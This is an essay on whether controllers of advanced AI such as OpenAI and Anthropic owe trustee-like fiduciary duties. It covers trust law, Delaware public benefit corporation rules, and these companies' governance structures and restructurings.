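# Fiduciary duties of a steward of advanced AI: loyalty, care and impartiality

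## What a trustee owes, and who holds advanced AI

A fiduciary is someone who has power over another party's affairs and is legally required to use it for that party's benefit. Lawyers, guardians, company directors and trustees are all fiduciaries, and trustees owe the strictest duties. The word entered arguments about artificial intelligence in 2018, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a Charter with the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later went further in legal form by giving a trust a large role in choosing its board.

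In this debate, a steward is any person, firm, foundation or state that controls advanced AI and, by its own account or someone else's, holds it for others. The term has no fixed legal meaning, but "trustee" does, developed over centuries of cases, so a trustee's duties are a natural standard for judging that claim.

### How a trust works

A trust separates control of property from the right to benefit from it. The person who creates the trust, the settlor, transfers property to a trustee with instructions called the terms of the trust. The trustee becomes the legal owner but may use the property only for the beneficiaries.

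Suppose a man leaves $1 million to his sister as trustee. She must pay the income to his widow until the widow dies, then give the capital to his two children. The sister picks the investments and signs the cheques, but she may not spend the money on herself. The widow and children have no vote on how she manages it, but any of them can take her to court.

The court steps in only when a beneficiary complains or the trustee asks for guidance. It can then interpret the terms, order the sister to produce her accounts, undo a sale, make her repay a loss from her own money, or replace her. Enforcement therefore depends on someone who is able to complain. Such a person is easy to find in a family trust, but a purpose trust is harder to police because it has an aim in place of named beneficiaries. If the law counts that aim as charitable, the state's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf.

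### The duties

The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have enacted in some version, is the most convenient American statement of the duties. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's digest of the case law, covers the same ground in sections 77 to 83. Delaware, the legal home of both OpenAI and Anthropic, has its own trust statute, so the Code describes the general law rather than the text that would govern either company.

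Under the duty of loyalty in section 802, a trustee must administer the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". The no-conflict rule bars her from acting where her own interest and her duty might conflict, unless the trust's terms, a court or the beneficiaries authorise it. If the sister buys the trust's house for herself, the widow can have the sale undone even if the price was fair. Under the no-profit rule, a trustee must also give up any unauthorised gain from her position, such as a broker's commission, even if nobody lost by it.

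The duty of impartiality, in section 803, requires the trustee to give due regard to the beneficiaries' differing interests. It does not require equal shares. The sister could buy bonds that pay 5%, which would give the widow $50,000 a year. But with inflation at 3%, the children's $1 million would be worth about $554,000 in today's money after twenty years. Or she could buy shares that pay 1% and grow by 6% a year. The children would then inherit about $1.8 million in today's money, but the widow's income would start at $10,000 a year. Either choice might be a breach if the sister made it without considering the interests of those it disadvantaged.

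Section 804 sets the duty of care, or prudence. A trustee must manage the trust as a prudent person would, with reasonable care, skill and caution, in view of its purposes and circumstances. Courts judge her conduct at the time, whether or not an investment later pays off, so losing money on one she chose carefully is not a breach.

Section 813 requires the trustee to keep beneficiaries reasonably informed, answer their requests promptly and send them a report at least once a year on the property, the debts, the receipts and her own pay. The other duties depend on this one, because a widow who never learns that her sister-in-law bought the house cannot ask a court to undo the sale.

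The settlor can change most of these duties, because under section 105 the terms of the trust override the Code except on a short list of points. He may let his sister buy the house, favour the widow over the children, or keep the whole fund in shares of the family firm. He cannot release his sister from the duty to act in good faith and in line with the trust's purposes, excuse bad faith or reckless indifference, or remove the court's power to intervene. The Code also protects a core of the duty to inform, but states may choose whether to adopt that protection, and several have weakened it. The settlor's freedom matters particularly for AI companies, because a company that wants to look bound usually writes the terms itself.

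### Trustees and directors

Most people who govern AI developers are directors, not trustees, and their legal duties are less strict. The table gives the usual American rules, with Delaware's rules for the two kinds of company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public benefit.

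| | Owes loyalty to | When personal interest conflicts | Standard of care | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | The beneficiaries or the purpose, alone | Beneficiary can undo the deal, fair or not, unless authorised | Reasonable care, skill and caution | Beneficiaries; attorney general for a charitable trust |
| Charity director | The charity and its stated purpose | Permissible if disinterested directors approve or the deal is fair | Usually liable only for gross negligence | Chiefly the attorney general |
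| Ordinary company director | The company and its stockholders | Permissible with independent approval or on fair terms | Courts defer unless the director was grossly negligent | Stockholders |
| PBC director | The company and its stockholders, with a duty to balance three interests | Loses the special statutory protection for that decision | Informed, and within the bounds of sound judgement | Stockholders; suits over the balance need a minimum holding |

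Many courts hold charity directors to the company standard, not the trust standard, although these directors might seem closest to trustees because nobody owns a charity. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), a case about a Washington hospital's finances, a federal court applied the company standard to the hospital's directors, reasoning that their work hardly differed from that of other directors. Charity directors also owe a duty of obedience, which requires them to keep to the charity's stated purpose.

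The PBC standard is newer, and the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for company and trust disputes, first applied it to a change of control in July 2026. Two large lenders to MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had obtained the right to convert debt into shares, which would have left them with 85% of the company. Other stockholders sued, claiming that the board's special committee had not searched properly for a better offer. The court dismissed the claim, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. PBC directors have other interests to weigh, so they are exempt from the *Revlon* duty, named after an earlier case, which requires ordinary directors who sell control to seek the best price.

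The statute also gives directors a safe harbour. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court held that to show a PBC board was uninformed, a plaintiff must plead an unreasonable failure on all three interests, and these plaintiffs had faulted only the search for money. The court left open whether closer scrutiny might apply in a later case. The safe harbour seems to protect both directors who turn down a high price for the sake of the mission and directors who look into the mission, find it expensive and give it little weight.

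### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, recounts how OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and over $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of profits capped at 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024, other investors supplied $6.6 billion on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company with no such cap.

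In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and split in two. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation in which the Foundation owned about a quarter of the stock. A memorandum of understanding with the California attorney general describes the arrangement and sets conditions on it.

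According to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, the Foundation controls OpenAI through a special share of Class N stock, separate from its equity stake. This share gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the company's articles leave undefined. The Foundation could sell its entire stake, which Bracy put at 26% in July 2026, and still choose the board. Any new shares issued since then would have diluted that stake. Both writers belong to a coalition that campaigns for tighter oversight of OpenAI, so their view of the risks is partisan, but the share structure itself separates the Foundation's control from its stake.

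This broadly resembles a trust, in that a charity controls something valuable for a purpose. But the stated purpose has changed. Mint reported that OpenAI's 2023 mission statement referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that the tax form for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely". The wording matters for directors with a duty of obedience, because they have to obey the stated purpose.

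The Charter's fiduciary sentence has also lost prominence. On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles*, signed by Altman (2026) as chief executive. Euronews (2026) compared the two texts and found the mission of benefiting all of humanity in both, but quoted the fiduciary sentence only from the Charter. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, from a minor trade site, explicitly states that the new text omits the phrase, and notes a shift from promises about OpenAI's own conduct towards recommendations for governments and the world at large. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by the five new principles. It is unclear whether the company ever formally withdrew the Charter. The safest reading is that the sentence records what OpenAI professed in 2018 and, as of December 2026, is no longer part of the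 company's working statement of principles.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the public benefit in its certificate of incorporation as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company completed its public offering in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on the 19th. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The new public stockholders have very little control, because two shares carry most of it.

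The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share, which pays no dividends and generally carries no vote except on directors. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said the Trust was a purpose trust under Delaware common law, with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), there were four trustees as of October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who heads a global health charity and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

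Founder LLC, a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders formed, holds the other, the Class F share. This share has no economic rights either, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors outside the Trust's group. Inside Founder LLC each founder has one vote, Financial Express reports. Each also kept about 240 million Class A shares, a holding worth some $20 billion at the offer price. In its filing Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase that The Standard (2026) picked out in a Reuters report. So Anthropic has two sets of people in a steward's position, and only the trustees have had to keep clear of a stake in the company. (Anthropic has a Class N stock as well. It is non-voting stock, held mainly by business partners, and has nothing in common with OpenAI's Class N beyond the letter.)

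The Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, according to an Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other stockholders elect three more, and the founders have the majority in that vote. The Trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Many accounts, including The Tech Portal's, are less exact and give the Trust four seats. If the committee refused consent, the Trust would have three votes against the founders' three. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the AP that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and have to work through the directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

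The Trust has not always used the power it had. Before the offering, it could fill four seats outright but had left one of them vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

Others can also change the Trust without its agreement. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers even if the trustees objected. loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the later filing to mean that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. In a family trust, the Uniform Trust Code makes the trustee answerable to the settlor, not the beneficiaries, for as long as the settlor keeps the power to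 revoke the trust. Anthropic's stockholders are not a settlor, and the threshold is high, but trustees who know who can overrule them still have a reason to consider what those people want.

### Being a fiduciary, and saying so

Discussions of AI companies as trustees tend to conflate three questions: whether a steward is legally a fiduciary, whether it should be one, and whether it only claims to be one.

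The legal duties of those who control advanced AI depend on their position. The directors of OpenAI Group and of Anthropic owe fiduciary duties to their companies and stockholders. The public benefit corporation (PBC) statute requires them to weigh the interests of everyone the company affects, but it gives those people no duty they can enforce. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the PBC form does not make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation owe their duties to a charity and its mission. Anthropic's trustees come closest to the trustee model, since they are trustees of an actual trust, but the trust's purpose is the same as the company's. Anthropic describes their task as ensuring that the company responsibly balances stockholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of those it affects, so a trustee who was perfectly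 loyal under those terms would not always put humanity first.

Controlling a company can itself create fiduciary duties. Delaware treats a stockholder as a controller, with these duties, if it holds a majority of the votes or has the right to cause the election of a board majority. The Legal 500's *Delaware's New Safe Harbor Statute* (2026) discusses an October 2026 ruling involving an investor with about 29% of a company's stock and a contractual right to nominate most of its board. The investor argued that it was not a controller and so owed no fiduciary duties. The article interprets the ruling to mean that such contractual rights can be enough. By that test, Founder LLC looks like a controller of Anthropic and the Foundation looks like a controller of OpenAI Group. The Trust is a closer call because of the seventh seat. There are no reported court decisions on any of the three. A controller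 owes its duties to the company and its other stockholders, so those duties would do little for the rest of the world.

A steward does not necessarily become a trustee by calling itself one. An owner can create a trust by declaration, without handing anything over, but the declaration must show an intention to be legally bound and must identify the property. The Charter sentence identifies no property, and it appears next to a promise to "minimize conflicts of interest", whereas a trustee would have to avoid them or get permission. The sentence is intelligible as a statement of aims, but it would probably fail as a declaration of trust.

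No statute establishes whether developers of advanced AI ought to owe the public a trustee's duties. Fiduciary law developed around people who hand power over their affairs to someone they cannot easily watch. The public is in a somewhat similar position with the few companies that build the most capable AI, except that it never handed them that power. A legislature could impose a trustee's duties on a developer that has never called itself a trustee, but it would need a reason that does not depend on any company's charter.

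## The view that AI stewards should be bound as strictly as trustees

Those who want AI stewards to have a trustee's duties argue partly from OpenAI's history as a charity and partly from the way people rely on chatbots. Both arguments depend on an explanation of why anyone is a fiduciary. One possible explanation is power. The people who control advanced AI make decisions that could affect everyone, and almost nobody outside their companies can check those decisions.

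### Why power creates duties

In *fiduciary duties*, an entry in a dictionary of law and economics, the legal scholar Tamar Frankel starts from services that are useless unless the client hands over power. An investment manager needs control of her client's money, and that control also lets her steal it. In Frankel's example, nobody would hand over $100 for an expected gain of $5 if there were a 50% chance of embezzlement. The client could watch the manager, but that takes time and the expertise he is paying for. Results are also a poor guide, since a lawyer may argue brilliantly and lose, and years may pass before anyone notices a fault in a will. If neither the market nor the manager's own guarantees reduce the risk enough, duties of loyalty and care make it reasonable to trust her. Courts add new kinds of fiduciary when they think older protections have weakened. Frankel writes that physicians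 became fiduciaries as some came to own the pharmacies that supplied their patients.

Frankel's account shows why the duties are useful. In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* (2013), the legal theorist Paul Miller tries to explain why they demand loyalty. He defines a fiduciary relationship as one in which one party "exercises discretionary power over the significant practical interests of another". When a trustee sells a house that belongs to the trust, she uses a power that the settlor once had and set aside for the beneficiaries. Miller sees that power as the beneficiaries' own means of pursuing their aims, which the trustee merely operates. If she uses it for herself, she takes something of theirs, so she must give up any profit even if they are no poorer.

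### Whether control of AI fits

Discretion is the easiest condition to satisfy, because a developer decides what to train, how much to test it, when to release it and how it behaves afterwards. Developers themselves say that the interests at stake are large. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter about OpenAI, quotes the company's warning that a misaligned superintelligent system "could cause grievous harm to the world".

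Outsiders also find monitoring very hard. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that users cannot see a developer's training data, evaluation procedures or process for revising a model. People who have never used the product know even less. Like Frankel's faulty will, a gap in a safety test may not show until it matters.

Whether outside controls are weak is more debatable. Competition gives some protection to customers, who can switch to a rival, but none to bystanders harmed by someone else's use of a model. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, argued that state attorneys general lack the resources and political will to hold companies to account, but he proposed a federal charter for AI laboratories rather than a trustee's duty. If Congress created an effective regulator, Frankel's reason for imposing fiduciary duties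 would be weaker.

Control of AI seems to fail the entrustment condition. In Frankel's account, a client gives a manager power so that the manager can serve the client. AI developers bought their chips, hired their researchers and trained their models without anyone giving them power on the public's behalf. The campaign over OpenAI's structure avoided this difficulty because it concerned a charity.

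### The argument from OpenAI's charitable purpose

In April 2025 OpenAI was planning to move control of its business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. Hedley, who used to work at OpenAI, and more than thirty others, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change.

The signatories began with the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Building AGI is only one means to that purpose. They then cited *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They argued that the nonprofit's most useful asset was its control of a leading AI developer, and that it could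 not sell that control even at a fair price because no sum would buy back the same influence over AGI. OpenAI intended the nonprofit to support health care, education and science instead. Hedley and colleagues compared this to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

OpenAI argued that it needed ordinary shares to attract investors and staff. The signatories replied that a competitive advantage for OpenAI helps humanity only if humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead, and that the main reason to believe this was the duty OpenAI wanted to remove. That is a good answer to a plan that drops the duty, but it is less persuasive as proof that no sum of money could make up for losing control, because control of a laboratory that falls behind for lack of money would also do little for the mission.

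On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a second *Not For Private Gain* letter, Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and colleagues (2025) welcomed the change but argued that power over the board was not enough. The operating agreement then in force put the company's duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. PBC directors, by contrast, must balance the mission against stockholders' returns, whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for choosing profit, replacements facing the same facts would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice.

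The change would also limit the attorneys general. They supervise the charity, so their power over the business extends only as far as the charity's. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, warned that the officials might end up "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". Stockholders could sue, but the second letter found no reported case of stockholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit. (The MPower plaintiffs of 2026 complained about the price instead.) The signatories therefore urged the attorneys general to make OpenAI write a primary duty to the mission into the new company's certificate, and give either the nonprofit or an independent body enough power to enforce it.

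Both letters concern proposals, not the terms that OpenAI agreed with the two attorneys general in October 2025. Those terms require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, which meets part of the complaint about the directors' weaker duty. The letters also asked for less than a trustee's full duties. The first called for a majority of the nonprofit's board to have no personal interest in the business, whereas a strict trust rule would require this of every member.

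### Users as beneficiaries

Other writers begin with the user. More than a decade ago Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" with duties to their users, but the idea never took hold in law. William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that this was because platforms lacked three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by users, and vulnerability based on trust. Companies now cultivate all three by marketing AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions. Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself, and how users actually rely on it. Where the facts support a fiduciary relationship, the company would owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that it could not disclaim in its terms of service.

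Lange reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He argues that a fiduciary must have not only discretion over someone's welfare but also have undertaken to act in that person's interest, and the person must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Discretion alone is not enough, because employers have it and are not their employees' fiduciaries. A developer gives such an undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user. The undertaking is stronger if the system is meant for companionship or sensitive advice, invites people to disclose a lot, and keeps them coming back for months.

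In Lange's account, the developer then owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty would require the developer to keep its interest in user engagement from influencing decisions about the model's behaviour, for example by separating the teams responsible for each. If it could not, it would have to stop the conflicted activity. Candour would require notice before a major change. Lange cites De Freitas and colleagues, who found that the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold after an unannounced update to the companion app Replika.

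*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) adds practical examples. For instance, a chatbot that gives advice on small-business loans would have to disclose that payday lenders had funded its owner. Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot owe anyone a duty by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

These proposals are less strict than the word "fiduciary" suggests. Lange lets a developer consider its commercial interests as long as it does not put them above the user's, whereas a trustee may not act for her own profit without authorisation. Lange's reasoning supports a duty of loyalty to users, but not obviously one as strict as a trustee's.

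### From one user to all of humanity

Marks limits the duties he describes to a particular deployment, and says a company does not owe them to its users at large. Extending them to humanity is therefore a much larger step than adding users, and it changes the relationship in three ways.

A farmer who has never used an AI assistant has delegated nothing to it, unlike a user who chooses one, tells it about her debts and acts on its advice. The lack of individual delegation does not by itself rule out a fiduciary duty, because the children in a family trust delegated nothing either. Their father did it for them, and Miller accepts that a fiduciary's power can come from a benefactor, such as a settlor or the state. OpenAI's nonprofit has benefactors of a kind in the donors who gave it $130.5 million for its stated mission, but a developer that raised all its money from investors has nobody in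 that role.

People also cannot opt out of the effects of advanced AI. *Fiduciary Law* (Frankel, 1983) contrasts fiduciary relations with status relations, such as those of feudal society, in which one party controls what the other needs and the law does little to restrain it. Fiduciaries rarely have a monopoly, so clients can often choose among them. AI can still affect a user's job or the course of a war after she cancels her subscription. By Frankel's categories, humanity is in some ways closer to the feudal dependant than to the client. Supporters of strict duties see this as a reason for more protection. The example of parents supports their view, since the law treats parents as fiduciaries of their children, who cannot leave.

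The duties are also harder to relax because humanity cannot leave the relationship. Frankel argues that people can waive a fiduciary's duty only if they have clear notice and the information to decide independently. She doubts the quality of consent even from public shareholders. Humanity could not consent at all, so a court or legislature would have to approve any exception.

Finally, humanity has no single set of interests. It may be difficult to work out what is good for one user, but loyalty to her is at least owed to a definite person. Releasing a powerful model a year early might help patients waiting for a new drug and hurt workers whose jobs the model replaces. Undivided loyalty to humanity would forbid the steward to decide on the basis of its own share price, but it would not settle whether to release the model. Lange confines his account to the individual user and leaves conflicts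 between users for later work.

### The argument in steps

With those differences in view, the case for trustee-level duties runs as follows.

1. Whoever controls advanced AI has wide discretion over interests that matter greatly to everyone.
2. The people affected cannot monitor how the steward uses that discretion, and markets and regulators do not adequately protect them.
3. Anyone with such power over people who cannot protect themselves owes them undivided loyalty. **(The weakest premise.)**
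4. So the steward owes humanity undivided loyalty.
5. A director's duties permit divided loyalty, and a trustee's do not.
6. So the law should bind the steward as strictly as a trustee.

The first two premises are factual and fairly strong. The fifth is roughly true of the ordinary rules, although the terms of a trust can relax them. The third has obvious counterexamples. Suppose a company owns the only bridge into a town, and the residents depend on it but cannot inspect the steel. The law may require the company to keep the bridge safe and charge fair tolls, but it does not require the company to run the bridge solely for the residents' benefit. Great power over people is a good reason for safety rules, liability and regulation, but a duty of undivided loyalty needs a further reason.

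Miller uses "power" to mean authority derived from someone else's legal capacity, and he expressly rejects the idea that relative strength or influence is enough. On his theory, a trustee owes loyalty because she is using the beneficiaries' means, whereas the bridge company is using its own, and so, on the face of it, is an AI developer. The comparison with trustees is weaker still if fiduciary duties are what *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (Easterbrook and Fischel 1993) takes them to be, terms the parties would have agreed to if bargaining took little time or money, because humanity and the developers have no contract for those terms to complete.

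A supporter could answer that these theories explain existing law, while the question is what the law ought to be. Frankel's point about the cost of monitoring might then apply to any unchecked power, however the holder acquired it. But the duties she describes exist to encourage people to entrust power to someone who provides a useful service. When nobody is deciding whether to entrust that power, her reasoning still supports some form of control, but a supporter would have to show that a duty of loyalty would work better than licensing or safety inspections.

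The better reply is that some stewards have supplied the missing reason by publicly promising to act for others. Lange holds that an undertaking makes a relationship fiduciary. Miller accepts that an undertaking can sometimes be enough where express conferral is impossible, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient who has nobody to consent for her. Humanity cannot give express consent either. OpenAI's promise also went well beyond the Charter's one sentence. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Hedley and colleagues objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, had repeatedly benefited from its charitable structure, and now wanted to discard that structure under the kind of pressure it existed to resist. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

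This only partly repairs the third premise. The doctor has one patient and a narrow task, and her authority ends when the patient can decide for herself, whereas a promise to humanity is open-ended. Lange's test also requires reasonable reliance, which is easier to show for OpenAI's donors, or for employees who joined because of the mission, than for billions of people who have never heard of the Charter.

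The reply also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that has said nothing about humanity would escape the duty. Fiduciary law has the same asymmetry elsewhere, since a friend who declines to become a trustee owes none of the duties that come with accepting. A legislature that wanted to bind the silent company too would have to impose the role without its acceptance, as the law does with parents.

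## The view that a steward may balance its mission against profit

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose a legal form in which directors weigh the mission against stockholders' returns, mainly because they need to raise money. Developing advanced AI costs far more than donors will give. Investors can provide the money, but they are unlikely to do so if directors must ignore their interests. A developer without enough money falls behind and loses its influence over how the technology turns out. On this view, a steward that gives some weight to profit does more for humanity than one that gives it none and cannot afford to develop advanced AI.

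### The argument from capital

The fullest statement of the argument is OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its outside lawyers to the attorney general of California. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders had asked him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The lawyers replied that OpenAI's founders had expected donations to pay for the work, but that progress turned out to depend on computing. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

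Costs have kept rising. The Tech Portal reports that by autumn 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, more than 500 times the $130.5 million that donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit. Donations could not plausibly cover that amount. Sales now cover part of it, but only because investors paid for the earlier models.

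It is less clear that investors insist on directors who consider their interests. OpenAI told the attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had demanded a new structure. It said this was because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". That is mainly an objection to capped returns and an unfamiliar kind of share. OpenAI had warned investors since 2019 that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and Microsoft still invested over $13 billion.

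Anthropic's public offering is further evidence that investors will tolerate a mission. The new stockholders have little control, and the company had warned them that its purpose might cost them money. Yet the shares sold above the planned price range and rose 17% on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), even though the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October. But Anthropic's directors must consider stockholders' returns. No developer has tried to raise this much while binding its directors to the mission alone, so nobody knows whether investors would refuse those terms.

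The remaining step is that leading in AI brings influence. OpenAI's Charter held that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective in addressing AGI's impact on society. A leading developer decides how its own models behave and who may use them. For instance, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual power in cybersecurity. Anthropic could make that decision only because it had such a model.

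Legislatures and courts can change what all frontier developers do, so the developers are not the only ones with influence. The argument also holds only if rivals will proceed anyway. Even if they will, a place at the frontier benefits humanity only if the developer uses it differently from a company that pursues only profit. The firms' case therefore depends on what a duty to balance mission against profit makes directors do.

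### What the Delaware statute requires

Section 365(a) of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368 of the state's company law) requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit. The statute does not rank or weight them. The public benefit can conflict with the interests of the people affected. For example, a model that speeds up medical research may serve humanity in the long run while putting laboratory technicians out of work.

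The safe harbour at issue in the MPower case, section 365(b), protects decisions that are informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgement. Section 365(c) widens that protection by providing that owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with $20 billion in shares can therefore vote on whether to delay a profitable model and keep the protection, whereas a trustee in that position would need authorisation.

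The other extension limits directors' personal liability. If a director has no conflict, her failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under two other sections of the company law, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Those sections let a company shield honest directors from damages and pay their legal costs. A director who balances badly will therefore usually pay nothing, although a court could still block the decision.

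Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. At the offer price, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion, but $2 million bought about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. A group worried about AI safety could pool that much. To sue on the company's behalf, however, the group would generally need to have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision.

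*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's restructuring, suggests that Delaware's attorney general could also sue. That is doubtful for a claim about the balance itself, because section 367 covers "any other type of action" and makes no exception for the state. The attorney general has firmer authority over the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity.

Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company need not publish the report or use an outside standard unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

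### OpenAI's answer to the charitable-trust claim

The petitioners in California said that OpenAI's nonprofit held all its assets in charitable trust and had failed to protect them. If they were right, a duty to balance mission against profit could not simply replace the duties attached to those assets.

OpenAI's lawyers called the trust "purported" and said the claim that OpenAI had breached it had no factual or legal basis. Assuming for the sake of argument that a trust existed, they replied that nobody had diverted its assets. They said the nonprofit had transferred property to its new subsidiary in 2019 in return for a stake that represented fair market value, according to an independent valuation, and that it still held that stake. In a footnote, they left it to the courts to decide whether Elon Musk's early donations had created an enforceable trust.

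This answer depends on what the charity's assets were. The lawyers said they were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the business. If so, the charity would lose nothing by exchanging them for stock of equal value in a public benefit corporation. Hedley and colleagues thought the most useful asset was control of a leading developer, and they also valued the rule that put the mission before profit. On their view, the exchange gave up something that a valuation of the shares would not include. In their letter, the lawyers cited the old warning to investors as proof of OpenAI's commitment, though they were defending a structure whose directors would have to balance the mission against returns.

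The agreement of October 2025 kept the mission first in decisions on safety and security, so balancing applies to the rest of the business.

### What Anthropic tells investors

The cover of Anthropic's registration statement discloses the balancing duty to investors. A draft that Reuters saw in September 2026 warned that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of the shares, The Straits Times reported. According to NDTV Profit, the public filing warns that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even if this reduces near-term shareholder value.

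An ordinary board can defend almost any present sacrifice as an investment in later profits. By including the word "long-term", the draft went further and allowed sacrifices that never pay off.

The draft also cited Anthropic's decision not to develop image and video generation models so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. But a company short of computing power might make the same choice for commercial reasons. After a close reading of the public filing, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

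The warnings affect what stockholders can reasonably complain about. Frankel would let people waive a fiduciary's duty only if they had clear notice, and anyone who bought shares after reading the prospectus had notice that the mission might reduce their returns. But the warnings permit Anthropic to sacrifice returns for its mission without requiring it to. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic also told investors it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose.

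### What the duty forbids

A well-advised company that cared only about profit would also spend heavily on safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's filing listed safety incidents among the things that could bring regulation, damage its reputation and hurt its business. So only a case in which the harm falls mainly on other people can show what the balancing duty adds.

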